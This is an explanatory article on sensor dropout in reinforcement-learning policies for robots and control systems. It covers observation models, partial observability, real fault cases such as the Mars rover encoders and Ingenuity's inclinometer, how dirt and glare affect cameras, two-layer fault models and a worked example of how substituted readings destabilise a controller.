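# Sensor dropout in deployed reinforcement-learning policies

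## What a learned policy reads from its sensors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score well. Training produces a *policy*, a function that turns the current sensor readings, and sometimes past ones, into the next action. This function is now usually a neural network. Researchers have trained policies to play Go, control the plasma in a fusion reactor and make four-legged robots jump over gaps.

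Sensor dropout occurs when a sensor that feeds the policy stops giving usable data, temporarily or permanently. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual causes as hardware malfunction, physical damage and environmental interference, such as dust on a camera lens. A neural network produces an output for any input of the right size. So unless engineers have added a check, the policy keeps issuing actions computed from numbers that no longer describe the world.

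### Once round the control loop

In *Beyond Egocentric Limits*, Rahem and Suleiman (2025) trained a policy in simulation for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to cross ramps, gaps, hurdles and high steps. The *state* of the robot and its surroundings at any moment includes the position and speed of every limb, the shape of the ground, the friction under the feet and the weight the robot carries. Sensors measure some of this state. Joint encoders measure angles, an inertial unit measures tilt and rotation, and a depth camera measures the distance to the surface seen at each pixel.

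Software then gathers the readings into one list of numbers, the *observation*. For the Go2, the list begins with 36 numbers from proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own body: 12 joint angles, 12 joint velocities, the roll and pitch of the trunk, its linear and angular velocity in three directions each, and four indicators of which feet touch the ground. Two depth images of 87 by 58 pixels follow, one from a camera on the robot and one from a remote camera that a drone might carry overhead. The last entry, one or zero, indicates whether the remote camera is available.

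The network uses this list to compute the *action*, which here is a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The legs move, the state of the world changes, and the loop repeats, 50 times a second. The cameras deliver only ten images a second, so the network uses each image for five decisions.

A simulator can supply quantities that a real robot has no instrument for. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) describes the same loop on a physical G1 humanoid that balances on one leg, also at 50 decisions a second. The software reconstructs every term about the robot's own state from the joint encoders and the inertial unit. No onboard sensor directly measures the body's absolute position or linear velocity, so the software sets both to zero and structures the calculation so that they cancel out. It calculates the motion of the centre of mass from joint angles, joint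 velocities, the gyroscope and the direction of gravity. One bad encoder can therefore corrupt several entries in the list, because its error carries over into everything the software derives from that joint.

### Reward, return and value

During training, the robot receives a *reward* after each action. Rahem and Suleiman built their reward from 13 terms. Two terms encourage the robot to move towards the next waypoint at the commanded speed and to face the right way. The other eleven mostly discourage problems such as jerky motion, high torque, stumbling and stepping on edges. The weights reflect the designers' priorities, with 1.5 for progress towards the waypoint and minus 10 for a collision of the thigh or calf.

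The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between zero and one. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at each step. The discounted sum then equals the expected total reward without discounting. With a common setting of 0.99, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second.

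Two functions describe how good a situation is. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy acts from then on. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a first, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The two are linked:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose the Go2 stands at the edge of a gap. A long stride has a high Q-value and a short one a low Q-value, and the difference between them is the future reward lost by choosing the short stride once. A broken camera changes which stride the policy picks but not the Q-values, because the gap is as wide as before.

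Imitation learning does without most of this. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that the reward is often unavailable or unused, and that the aim is to reproduce what an expert does. Evidence from both kinds of training is relevant to sensor dropout because both produce a function from observations to actions, and dropout affects that function's input after training. The Go2 policy combines the two. Rahem and Suleiman used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" with access to exact facts about the terrain that no robot would have, then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher's actions from camera images.

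### When the latest observation is enough

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities T and the reward function R. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. An MDP also assumes that the robot always knows the current state, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

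Under those assumptions, memory is useless because the current observation determines the state, and the state contains everything that matters for the future. Kaelbling and colleagues cite a proof that, when rewards are discounted and the task has no fixed end, some policy that uses only the current state is optimal from every starting state. An engineer who trains a policy in a simulator that exposes the full state therefore has good reason to leave memory out.

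In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) compared a plain network that received only the current observation with several networks that had some form of memory. They trained the policies on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for benchmarks, in which simple jointed figures learn to run or hop. With all sensors working, the plain network often earned the highest returns. Memory did help on one task, HalfCheetah, where a Transformer (a network that looks back over a window of recent observations) did best. On the harder tasks, the networks with memory did worse than the plain one to varying degrees, which suggests that memory hurts performance when it isn't needed.

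In many tasks, the current observation is not sufficient even when every sensor works. A single frame of a video game, for example, does not show which way the ball is moving. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) mentions one common fix, which is to feed the network four frames at once. The student policy for the Go2 likewise has a memory component for its depth images. But where designers judged the current observation sufficient, they were considering a robot whose sensors all worked.

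### How a fault changes the problem

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, models an agent that cannot see the whole state. It adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and an *observation function*, which gives the probability of each observation after an action has led to a given state. The state still obeys the Markov property, but the policy no longer has direct access to the state.

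An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows what a policy loses when it uses only its current sensor reading. A robot is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east or west, it goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise. If a wall blocks the move, it stays put. It is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares. After one move east that does not reach the goal, the probabilities that it is in the first, second and fourth squares are 10, 45 and 45 percent. After a second such move, they are 10, 16 and 74 percent. The robot has probably been in the fourth square since the start and should now go west.

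Because the observation has been the same throughout, a policy that maps the latest observation to a fixed action must choose the same direction every time. If that direction is east, a robot in the fourth square keeps pushing against the wall until a move happens to fail. Choosing at random between east and west does somewhat better, but to do well, the robot has to keep track of what it has done and seen. Kaelbling and colleagues call the running set of probabilities a *belief state* and show that, when correctly computed, it contains everything in the history that is relevant to the decision.

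A sensor fault can turn a fully observable problem into a partially observable one in the middle of a run. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues write the policy's input as m ⊙ h(s), where h(s) is the list of readings in state s when every sensor works, and m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which sensors are up. Each reading is multiplied by its one or zero, so a failed sensor always reads zero. Once a joint encoder drops out, states that differ only in the angle of that joint all give the same observation, like the identical squares in the corridor, although they may call for quite different actions.

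The condition of the sensor is a second hidden quantity. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* treats malfunctioning sensors as a case of partial observability because the policy ordinarily gets no reading of whether its sensors work. In the experiments of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues, the software rescales the readings, so zero is an ordinary value and a zero from a dead sensor would look the same as a genuine one. They therefore append the list m, an example of an *availability mask*, to the observation. The flag for the Go2's remote camera serves the same purpose. A mask shows which sensors are working but does not recover the missing readings.

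Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also trained the same networks on the same tasks with sensors that failed and recovered at random, singly and in groups, leaving about 60 percent of the readings available on average. Every type of network earned less reward than it had with full observations. The plain network, often the best until then, lost the most on average, and its losses were especially large on the two tasks with hopping and walking figures. These policies had been trained with the faults and received the mask, two advantages that a policy trained only with working sensors lacks.

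### Noise, attacks and a borrowed name

Much of the research on robust reinforcement learning concerns disturbances other than sensor dropout, and good results there may not carry over. The most familiar disturbance is noise, a small error on every reading. If a knee is bent at 1.20 radians and the encoder is accurate to within 0.05, the policy receives a value between 1.15 and 1.25, which is wrong but still informative. If the encoder drops out and the software substitutes zero, the policy receives the reading for a straight leg. Nüßlein and colleagues point out that in most work on faulty observations the true state lies within a small distance ε of the observed one, whereas a sensor that has dropped out provides no meaningful data.

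Independent errors and outages also differ in how long they last. Independent errors tend to cancel over a run of readings, so a policy that errs slightly one way at one step will probably err the other way soon after. An outage lasts for many readings in a row. When Rahem and Suleiman simulated a lost link to the remote camera, the image stayed blank for at least about two seconds, or roughly 100 consecutive decisions. Nüßlein and colleagues assume that a sensor that fails at the start of an episode does not recover before the end. The distinction is slightly less clear for a sensor that freezes on its last reading, because its error starts at zero, but the error soon grows if the robot is moving.

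Adversarial perturbations are closer to noise than to dropout. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) considers an opponent who alters what the policy observes but not the real world. In one example, a car relies on a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. The opponent may pick the most damaging error, but only from a set of "neighboring" states around the true one. Zhang and colleagues impose that limit so that the observation stays meaningful even though it is inaccurate.

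Their remedy depends on the limit. It penalises the policy during training if its actions change much between a state and its permitted neighbours, which is sensible when the neighbours differ by a few centimetres. If the permitted set were wide enough to cover a dead sensor, the same penalty would push the policy to act alike whatever that sensor reads. That might be reasonable for a sensor of little importance, but it would be a poor way to treat the only camera that can see the gap. *MEMBOT* (2025), which deals with robots that have intermittent observations, finds that most earlier work either assumes steady, if noisy, readings or tests synthetic noise without lasting outages. A claim that a policy is robust to sensor error therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it for a sensor that fails outright.

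"Sensor dropout" can mean either a broken sensor on a working robot or a training method that prepares a policy for one. The method takes its name from dropout, which switches off random units inside a neural network during training. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, adapted dropout to switch off whole sensors and called the result Sensor Dropout. To stop the policy from depending too heavily on any one source of data, they randomly switched off up to two of a simulated car's three sources during training, which left seven possible combinations. *Masked training* is a less ambiguous name for the method, and it leaves "sensor dropout" to mean the fault.

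## How sensors fail and what signal the policy then receives

Simulated experiments usually represent a broken sensor as a reading of zero. Real faults produce a wider range of signals, depending on whether they occur in the sensor, the wiring, the radio link, the lens or the software between the sensor and the policy. Most documented cases come from machines with conventional control software, but they are still relevant to learned policies because a broken encoder sends the same numbers whatever program reads them.

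### Encoders, cables and radio links

The rock-grinding tool on NASA's Mars rover Opportunity had one encoder on its grinding motor and another on the motor that made the tool revolve. According to SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Rover Opportunity* (2007), the grinding encoder failed on 1 January 2007 and did not recover. The other encoder gave odd data on 25 October, then worked normally in diagnostic tests two and five days later. SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Opportunity Rover Finds Way to Brush Rock Surfaces Despite Setbacks* (2007) reported that it too had failed by mid-November. The tool's software had used the encoders to detect a stalled motor, so engineers used motor-current limits and contact switches instead. A sensor with an intermittent fault like this one can pass a test and then fail again the next time the machine moves.

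Faulty wiring is a more ordinary cause of sensor dropout. Roboticists surveyed in *Results of the Survey* (2017) named loose wires, sensor failures and lossy Wi-Fi connections as origins of their robots' failures. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) advises teams to glue screws in place, cover every wire connection and tie loose wires to the chassis, and warns that there is usually no good way to repair hardware on site. A cut cable stops the readings from every sensor it serves, probably for the rest of the day.

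Reconnecting a camera can itself cause a fault. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), which tested four policies trained by imitation on a small robot arm, warns that exposure, gain and white balance can silently reset when a camera is reconnected. The camera then works normally but produces images unlike those in the training data.

A radio link can fail while the sensor at the far end keeps working, as with the Go2's remote camera. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes exploring robots that drop radio relays along their route to maintain contact with one another. If a robot is out of contact for a while, it stops exploring and moves towards an area with a strong signal.

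Cold and impact can also damage a sensor. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity used an inclinometer, a pair of accelerometers, to measure the direction of gravity before take-off. In the Martian winter, the helicopter could no longer keep itself warm, and its interior cooled to about minus 80 °C at night. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* reports that the inclinometer stopped working and that such temperature swings can break components. An impact may crack a camera's lens without damaging its electronics. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing software that locates a camera from its own images, simulates such cracks for impacts of 300 to 600 newtons.

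### How dirt, water and glare change an image

A car's front camera sits behind the windscreen, but its side and rear cameras are usually exposed to the weather. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) describes how tyres splash mud and water onto these cameras and wind deposits dust on them. *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of driving images, divides soiling into opaque, typically from mud and dust, and transparent, typically from water and ice. This division is rough because water often makes part of an image opaque.

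A speck of dust on the lens appears as a diffuse dark spot because the camera focuses on the scene, and the speck is much too close to be in focus. NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) explains the effect with rays of light. Each pixel collects light through a cone, and a small speck on the front of the lens blocks only part of it. The pixel dims by the share of the cone's cross-section that the speck covers. The cones of neighbouring pixels overlap, so the speck dims them as well. The resulting spot has the shape of the camera's aperture, typically a circle.

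Suppose the cone of light reaching a pixel is 4 millimetres wide at the front of the lens, and a speck of dirt there is 1 millimetre wide. The speck covers one-sixteenth of the cone and dims the pixel by about 6 percent. If the camera narrows its aperture until the cone is 2 millimetres wide, the same speck blocks a quarter of the light, and the dark spot in the image is smaller. Dirt that is barely visible in dim light can therefore become obvious in sunlight, when the camera narrows its aperture.

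A dust speck's size has little effect on the width of the spot it produces, which the instrument's optics determine, but larger specks scatter more light. *Forward Modeling of Dust-Induced Stray Light in Ground-Based Coronagraphs* (2026), a paper on telescopes that observe the Sun's outer atmosphere, puts typical dust particles at 1 to 100 micrometres and the blur from defocus at millimetres. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) explains that dust inside a camera, on the protective layer just in front of the image sensor, casts a shadow that is dark and strong at small apertures and remains until someone cleans the sensor.

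Dirt also adds light. It scatters sunlight and other stray light towards the sensor, which brightens the affected patch. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, combine the two effects in one formula for the brightness of each pixel:

I = I₀ · a + c · b

*I₀* is the brightness a clean lens would record, and *a* is the fraction of that light that gets through the dirt. The pattern *b* describes how strongly the dirt scatters light into each pixel, and *c* is the total light that falls on the lens. Both *a* and *b* are smooth patterns because the dirt is out of focus, and they change only when the dirt changes.

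Suppose a is 0.7 in one patch and the scattered light c · b is 0.2, on a scale where 1 is white. A dark obstacle with a true brightness of 0.1 appears as 0.27, and the pale road behind it, with a true brightness of 0.8, appears as 0.76. The road is actually eight times as bright as the obstacle but appears less than three times as bright. The edge between them is fainter but still in the right place. Detail disappears completely only where a falls to zero.

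To check the model, Gu and colleagues projected shifting checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off no light, so any brightness there came from scattering. They used these pictures to calculate how the fully lit scene should look through the dirt, and the result differed from a real photograph by 0.6 percent on average.

The quantity c includes light from outside the picture, because the lens receives light from a wider area than the sensor records. When a robot turns towards the sun, its camera image can lose contrast in the dirty patches even if the sun never enters the frame. Simulations often leave this effect out. NASA Tech Briefs covers only dark spots, as does *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), which draws 30 to 100 dust grains per image and gives each a smooth drop in brightness. Tests on such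 images don't show how a policy handles the haze that appears when sunlight strikes a dusty lens.

A water drop on a camera lens acts as an extra lens and bends the light, so the detail behind it can appear in the wrong place. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) simulates drops by blurring and refracting several fixed regions of the image for a whole episode.

Glare can degrade an image even when the lens is clean. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) describes how light from a bright object scatters inside the camera and lowers contrast across the whole picture. If the light is strong enough, pixels saturate at their maximum value and lose detail. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports on a boat that collects floating waste under a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Reflections and rapid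 changes of light on the water could make parts of the image temporarily unusable. A polarimetric camera suppressed the reflections but could not recover the saturated pixels.

### Which signals look valid

The same physical fault can reach the policy in different forms, because the software between sensor and policy decides what to send when a reading is missing. The main forms are these:

| What the policy receives | How it arises | Does it look valid? |
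|---|---|---|
| Zero or another default | Software fills the gap left by a silent sensor | Yes, if the value is within the normal range |
| Freeze | Software repeats the last reading | Yes, especially if the robot is standing still |
| No reading, with a flag | Software marks the reading as missing | No, if the flag is correct |
| Drifting value | Wear or lost calibration adds a growing error | Yes, often for a long time |
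| Partly corrupted image | Dirt, water, glare or broken pixels spoil a region | Often, because the rest of the image is correct |

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* reports that both freezes and default values are frequently seen in real systems. A default stands out more when it replaces more of the observation. A single joint angle of zero is unremarkable, but in *MEMBOT* a fault sets the entire observation to zero, which for one group of its simulated arm tasks means 39 numbers. A working arm would hardly ever produce 39 zeros at once, so a network could learn to recognise that pattern even without an availability mask. A blackout is just as uniform, although a working camera in an unlit room produces much the same image.

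A freeze is harder to spot in a single observation because every frozen value was correct a moment ago. Only the lack of change reveals the fault, and a policy that receives just the latest observation cannot detect it. *Beyond Task Success* also tests images that arrive late by a fixed amount. These keep changing as the robot moves, so the delay can't be detected by looking for a lack of change.

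Drift introduces error gradually. If a gyroscope reads 0.1 degrees per second too high and the software estimates tilt by adding up its readings, the estimate is off by 6 degrees after a minute, although no single reading looks wrong. The paper by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues has "Sensor Drift" in its full title, but the sensors in their experiments deliver either the correct value or zero, so their results do not cover a slowly growing error.

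A flag's reliability depends on the check that sets it. After Ingenuity's inclinometer died, it kept sending what NASA called "garbage packets", so a check that tested only whether packets were arriving would have marked the sensor as healthy. NASA used a software patch it had prepared before the Mars landing to intercept the packets and replace them with ones built from the helicopter's other accelerometers, in the format the navigation software expected.

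In early 2022, a dust storm left debris around the edge of the window on the Ingenuity helicopter's downward-facing camera. Ingenuity navigates by tracking features on the ground, and NASA's *Dusty Flight 19 Completed and Looking Ahead to Flight 20* (2022) explains that the software could track the debris as if it were part of the ground. Because the debris moves with the camera, tracking it would suggest that the helicopter was standing still. The team solved the problem with a mask that excluded the dirty regions.

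An image can also look undamaged yet be unlike anything in training. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, images taken at the original light level differed more in colour from the training images than those taken in low light. Light-meter readings would therefore have wrongly indicated that the images taken at the original level were the closer match.

### Duration, correlation and dependence on the situation

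To train or test a policy against faults, researchers need a *fault model*, a rule that determines which sensors fail and when. The first property of such a rule is persistence, or how long each fault lasts. *Beyond Task Success* drops each new camera frame with 40 percent probability. If the losses are independent, a run of lost frames lasts 1.7 frames on average, and the chance of losing any given five in a row is about 1 percent. A loose connector is unlikely to cause only such short outages. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* varies the probability and length of a fault separately, which makes it possible to distinguish frequent short outages from rare long ones.

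The second property is correlation between sensor failures, which many models ignore by treating each failure as independent. If two cameras each fail on one day in ten, independent failures would disable both on one day in a hundred. If the failures instead come from dust clouds that cover both lenses, both cameras could fail together on one day in ten, which makes the second camera worthless as a backup. Such a *common-cause failure* can also affect parts other than sensors. The storm that dirtied Ingenuity's camera window also cut its solar power and left sand in the mechanism that controls the pitch of its rotor blades.

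The chance of a fault can also depend on the situation, including what the robot does. JPL's *Ingenuity Kicks Up Dust Cloud on Fourth Flight* (2021) shows the helicopter's own rotors raising dust. A robot that drives behind a thick wall may lose its radio link and can regain it by driving back. In these cases the policy influences its own sensor faults. If the fault model switches sensors off at random, regardless of what the robot is doing, the policy can't learn to avoid faults. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues use such a model and explicitly assume that faults are independent of the robot's state, partly because their bound on lost reward requires this assumption.

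### A two-layer model of sensor failure

The model of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues does represent duration and correlation. It divides the sensors into groups, which might share a power line or a communication cable. Each sensor has a condition z of its own, one if it is up and zero if it is down, and each group has a condition y of the same kind. A sensor delivers data only if both are up:

x = z · y

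At each step, a working sensor fails with probability p_fail, and a failed sensor recovers with probability p_recover. These probabilities depend only on the sensor's current state, so the process is a *Markov chain*. Groups of sensors fail and recover in the same way, with their own probabilities.

In the long run, a sensor must go down as often as it comes back. If π is the fraction of time that it is up, then π · p_fail = (1 − π) · p_recover. Solving for π, and multiplying by the same expression for the group, gives the fraction of time that the sensor delivers data:

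π_x = p_recover / (p_fail + p_recover) × p_recover,group / (p_fail,group + p_recover,group)

The multiplication is valid because the sensor and its group fail independently of each other.

In the published experiments, a working sensor has a 1 percent chance of failing at each step, and a failed one has a 90 percent chance of recovering. For a group of sensors, the chances are 55 percent and 90 percent. Taken separately, the sensor is therefore up 0.90 / 0.91 = 0.989 of the time and its group 0.90 / 1.45 = 0.621 of the time. The sensor works only when both are up, which is about 0.61 of the time. The paper gives 60 percent as the "effective recovery rate", but its formula for that rate multiplies the two recovery probabilities, which yields 81 percent. The 60 percent instead matches the fraction of time the sensor works.

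Almost all the missing data comes from the groups, so the kind of fault depends on how groups behave. A group that is down has a 90 percent chance of recovering at the next step, so an outage lasts 1 / 0.9 = 1.1 steps on average. A group that is up has a 55 percent chance of being down at the next step, so a working spell lasts only 1.8 steps on average. Because a group that is down has only a 10 percent chance of being down at the next step, an outage makes another one at the next step less likely. Outages are therefore shorter than they would be if each step were independent, with the same working fraction overall.

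If the three sensor groups fail independently, all three are down at about one step in 18. At those steps the policy receives only zeros and the availability mask. The chance that all three are still down at the next step is one in a thousand.

The paper studies "temporally persistent sensor failures". Its model can represent them, but the published settings produce a rapid flicker. Dividing both group probabilities by 100, to 0.55 and 0.9 percent, would keep the working fraction the same and lengthen the average outage to 111 steps, close to the shortest camera outage that Rahem and Suleiman simulated for the Go2.

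Nüßlein and colleagues chose the opposite extreme, with failures that last the whole episode. The following table compares four fault models in which a group of sensors is up 62 percent of the time, averaged over many episodes:

| Fault model | Chance that a group now down is down at the next step | Average outage |
|---|---|---|
| Published two-layer settings | 10 percent | 1.1 steps |
| Fresh random draw at every step | 38 percent | 1.6 steps |
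| Two-layer model with group probabilities divided by 100 | 99.1 percent | 111 steps |
| Failure for the whole episode | 100 percent | The whole episode |

A test that reports only the share of missing readings would make all four look equally severe. Under the published settings, the last real reading from a group that is down is usually one step old, so even a very short memory holds useful information. Nüßlein and colleagues point out that networks with memory can mitigate faults that last for a limited number of steps. When a sensor is dead from the first step of an episode, the policy has no earlier reading to remember and must rely on the remaining sensors.

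## How a missing reading leads to wrong actions

The first layer of a neural network multiplies each reading by a learned weight and adds up the results. It does exactly the same with a number that software has put in place of a missing reading. If w is the weight on that reading, the error in the sum is

error = w × (substitute value − true value)

Later layers apply nonlinear functions to these sums and combine them, but a similar rule roughly holds for the action, with w as the action's overall sensitivity to the reading. A fault does little immediate damage if the policy hardly uses the sensor or if the substitute value is close to the true reading.

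### What a zero means to the network

Engineers usually standardise readings before the network receives them, by subtracting the sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the software replaces a missing reading with zero, the effect depends on whether it does so before or after this step. Suppose a robot's knee angle averages 1.2 radians during walking, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A zero written before standardisation becomes (0 − 1.2) / 0.3 = −4, which represents a far straighter leg than any in training. A zero written afterwards stays 0, which represents the average angle of 1.2 radians.

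Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, used reinforcement learning to control the shape of the plasma in DIII-D, an experimental fusion device. They set a missing magnetic sensor's standardised reading to zero, which amounts to substituting the sensor's running average.

An average value is often closer to the truth than a raw zero, but it can still make a policy fail far more often. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, trained simulated robot arms by imitation to pick up a cube. Policies that received both depth and colour images succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than policies that received colour alone. The team then set every pixel in each depth image to that image's median depth. Success fell by 35 to 52 points, depending on the network that processed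 the colour images, which left these policies doing much worse than those that had never had depth.

Depth images from a different scene, which were wrong but looked realistic, reduced performance by only 8 to 33 points. Rasool and colleagues suggest that about three-quarters of the loss from the flat image may come from its unfamiliarity and the rest from the missing information.

A combination of readings can also be impossible even when each reading is normal on its own. For example, a knee angle of 1.2 radians and a high knee speed are both common in training, but a high speed while the angle stays at exactly 1.2 radians never occurs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar inputs, includes a fault of this kind, which shuffles some sensors' values over time so that each value remains plausible but no longer fits the others.

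The number of missing readings can also shift a network's output. Suppose a network adds up ten readings that are all close to 1, each with a weight of 0.1. The sum is about 1. If four sensors fail and read zero, it drops to about 0.6, although the environment hasn't changed. Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe this effect in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* and show that correcting for it improves performance. Sorokin and colleagues make a similar correction. When they mask 30 percent of the sensors in training, they multiply the remaining readings by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, to keep the overall signal at its usual strength.

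A network can act wrongly on a correct measurement if that measurement no longer means what it meant in training. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained policies to calm a simulated chaotic flow using eight sensors at fixed positions. Returns dropped markedly when they moved the sensors slightly. Every sensor still worked, but the network processed each reading as if it came from the old position.

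### How one wrong action leads to another

A single wrong action is often harmless, but it changes the next state, and the policy must choose its next action there, still without the sensor. As the errors add up, the robot may reach states that it rarely or never visited in training. The network has learned no good response to these states, so the robot may continue to act wrongly even though its working sensors give correct readings, and even if the failed sensor is repaired.

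*Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025) describes a track-following wheeled robot whose policy was trained with 20 new camera images a second and tested with as few as one. At that rate, the policy acts on each image for twenty times as long as in training. The resulting error probably arose because the robot turned too little on the first bend and carried the offset along the track. It turned too little again on the next bend, which went the other way, and this brought it back towards the correct line. Because the second mistake partly cancelled the first, a robot's final position can be a poor measure of how well it steered.

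Errors can also build up inside the network. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) trains several agents to work together and tests what happens when one agent's audio feed repeatedly turns to zeros. According to the paper, when half the input to a plain network suddenly becomes zero, the network's internal representation of the situation diverges and the policy cannot recover.

### A worked example with two sensors

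A mass that slides along a line shows how much depends on the sensor and on the substitute. Its position is x, its velocity is v, and the target is x = 0. At each step, the controller applies a force u, and the mass moves as follows:

x′ = x + 0.1v

v′ = v + 0.1u

The controller is u = −x − v. The first term pulls the mass towards the target, and the second opposes its motion. With both sensors working, each step multiplies the pair (x, v) by a matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.9). The determinant is 0.91 and the eigenvalues are a complex pair, so each has magnitude √0.91 = 0.954. The mass therefore oscillates around the target, and the oscillation shrinks by about 4.6 percent per step.

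Now the velocity sensor fails and reads zero. The force becomes u = −x, and the brake is gone. The size of the swing can be measured by x² + v², and after one step this becomes

(x + 0.1v)² + (v − 0.1x)² = 1.01 (x² + v²)

because the cross terms cancel. The swing therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5 percent a step, and doubles in about 139 steps. The exact rate depends on the length of the step, and very short steps would leave a swing that hardly grows. But the damping is gone in either case, and the mass never settles.

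If the velocity reading instead freezes at v₀, its value when the sensor failed, the force becomes u = −x − v₀. The damping is lost as before, but the controller also applies a constant push, so the mass swings around −v₀ instead of the target. Suppose the mass is passing the target at a velocity of 0.5 when the fault occurs. The swing then starts with an amplitude of 0.71 around −0.5, compared with 0.5 around the target under zero-filling.

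Losing the position sensor has a different effect. If position reads zero, the force is u = −v, so only the braking term remains. The velocity shrinks by 10 percent a step, and the mass travels a further distance v before it stops. A mass at x = 1 with a velocity of −0.4 comes to rest at 0.6, which is the wrong place.

If the position reading freezes at x₀, however, the controller keeps pulling in the same direction even after the mass passes the target. The velocity settles at −x₀, where the brake balances the pull, so the mass never stops. Starting at rest from x = 1, it is about 12 units beyond the target after 139 steps. If the velocity sensor had read zero over the same period instead, the swing would only have doubled, from 1 to 2.

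| Fault | Force | What the mass does |
|---|---|---|
| None | −x − v | Settles at the target |
| Velocity reads zero | −x | Swings around the target, ever more widely |
| Velocity freezes at v₀ | −x − v₀ | Swings around −v₀, ever more widely |
| Position reads zero | −v | Stops in the wrong place |
| Position freezes at x₀ | −x₀ − v | Moves away at a steady speed, unless x₀ is zero |

Losing the position sensor causes either the mildest failure in the table or the worst, depending on what the software substitutes for the missing reading. The effect of a frozen position reading also depends on when it freezes. If the mass is at the target at that moment, x₀ is zero and the fault is no worse than zero-filling.

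The error also takes time to appear. If the mass starts at rest from x = 1, its velocity after two steps is −0.19 with both sensors working and −0.20 when the velocity sensor reads zero. A test that compared only the first few actions would show almost no difference.

The simple controller here responds as sensibly to x = 10 as to x = 1 because it uses the same formula everywhere, but a neural network trained only on positions between −2 and 2 might do almost anything at x = 10. On a real robot, the swing could end in a collision long before x reaches 10.

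### Early tests on simulated robots

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, by researchers at Google and DeepMind, measured the effect of stuck and dropped sensors on four simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to swing a pole upright. In the others, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid have to walk. The team trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, each for 30,000 episodes from five random starting points.

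Each number in the observation could independently stick at its last value or drop to zero. The team varied the probability of a fault from 1 to 70 percent and its length from 1 to 50 steps. Both types of fault significantly lowered the final scores.

These policies trained with the faults switched on, and their scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training. The results therefore show how well a policy can learn with unreliable sensors, but not how much performance drops when a sensor breaks on a policy trained with perfect ones.

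The researchers also combined the sensor faults with other difficulties, including delays, noise and changes to the robot's body. At the easy level, a number had a 1 percent chance of sticking and a 1 percent chance of dropping, for one step each time. The medium level raised this to 5 percent and five steps, and the hard level to 10 percent and ten steps. Those settings imply that about a fifth of the readings are zero at any moment at the medium level, and more than half at the hard level, before counting the stuck ones. D4PG earned these scores, out of a maximum of 1,000:

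| Task | No difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO did slightly worse on most tasks, and its humanoid scored about 1 even at the easy level. Each easy difficulty alone had left performance close to the best possible, so the sensor faults cannot explain the whole drop at that level. The combined scores do not show how much of the drop the faults caused.

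At the easy level, the four-legged robot kept 79 percent of its score, while the humanoid kept 11 percent. In a separate test where the robots repeated each action for several steps, the researchers attributed a similar difference to stability. A four-legged robot can act wrongly for a few steps and stay standing, whereas a humanoid needs constant correction.

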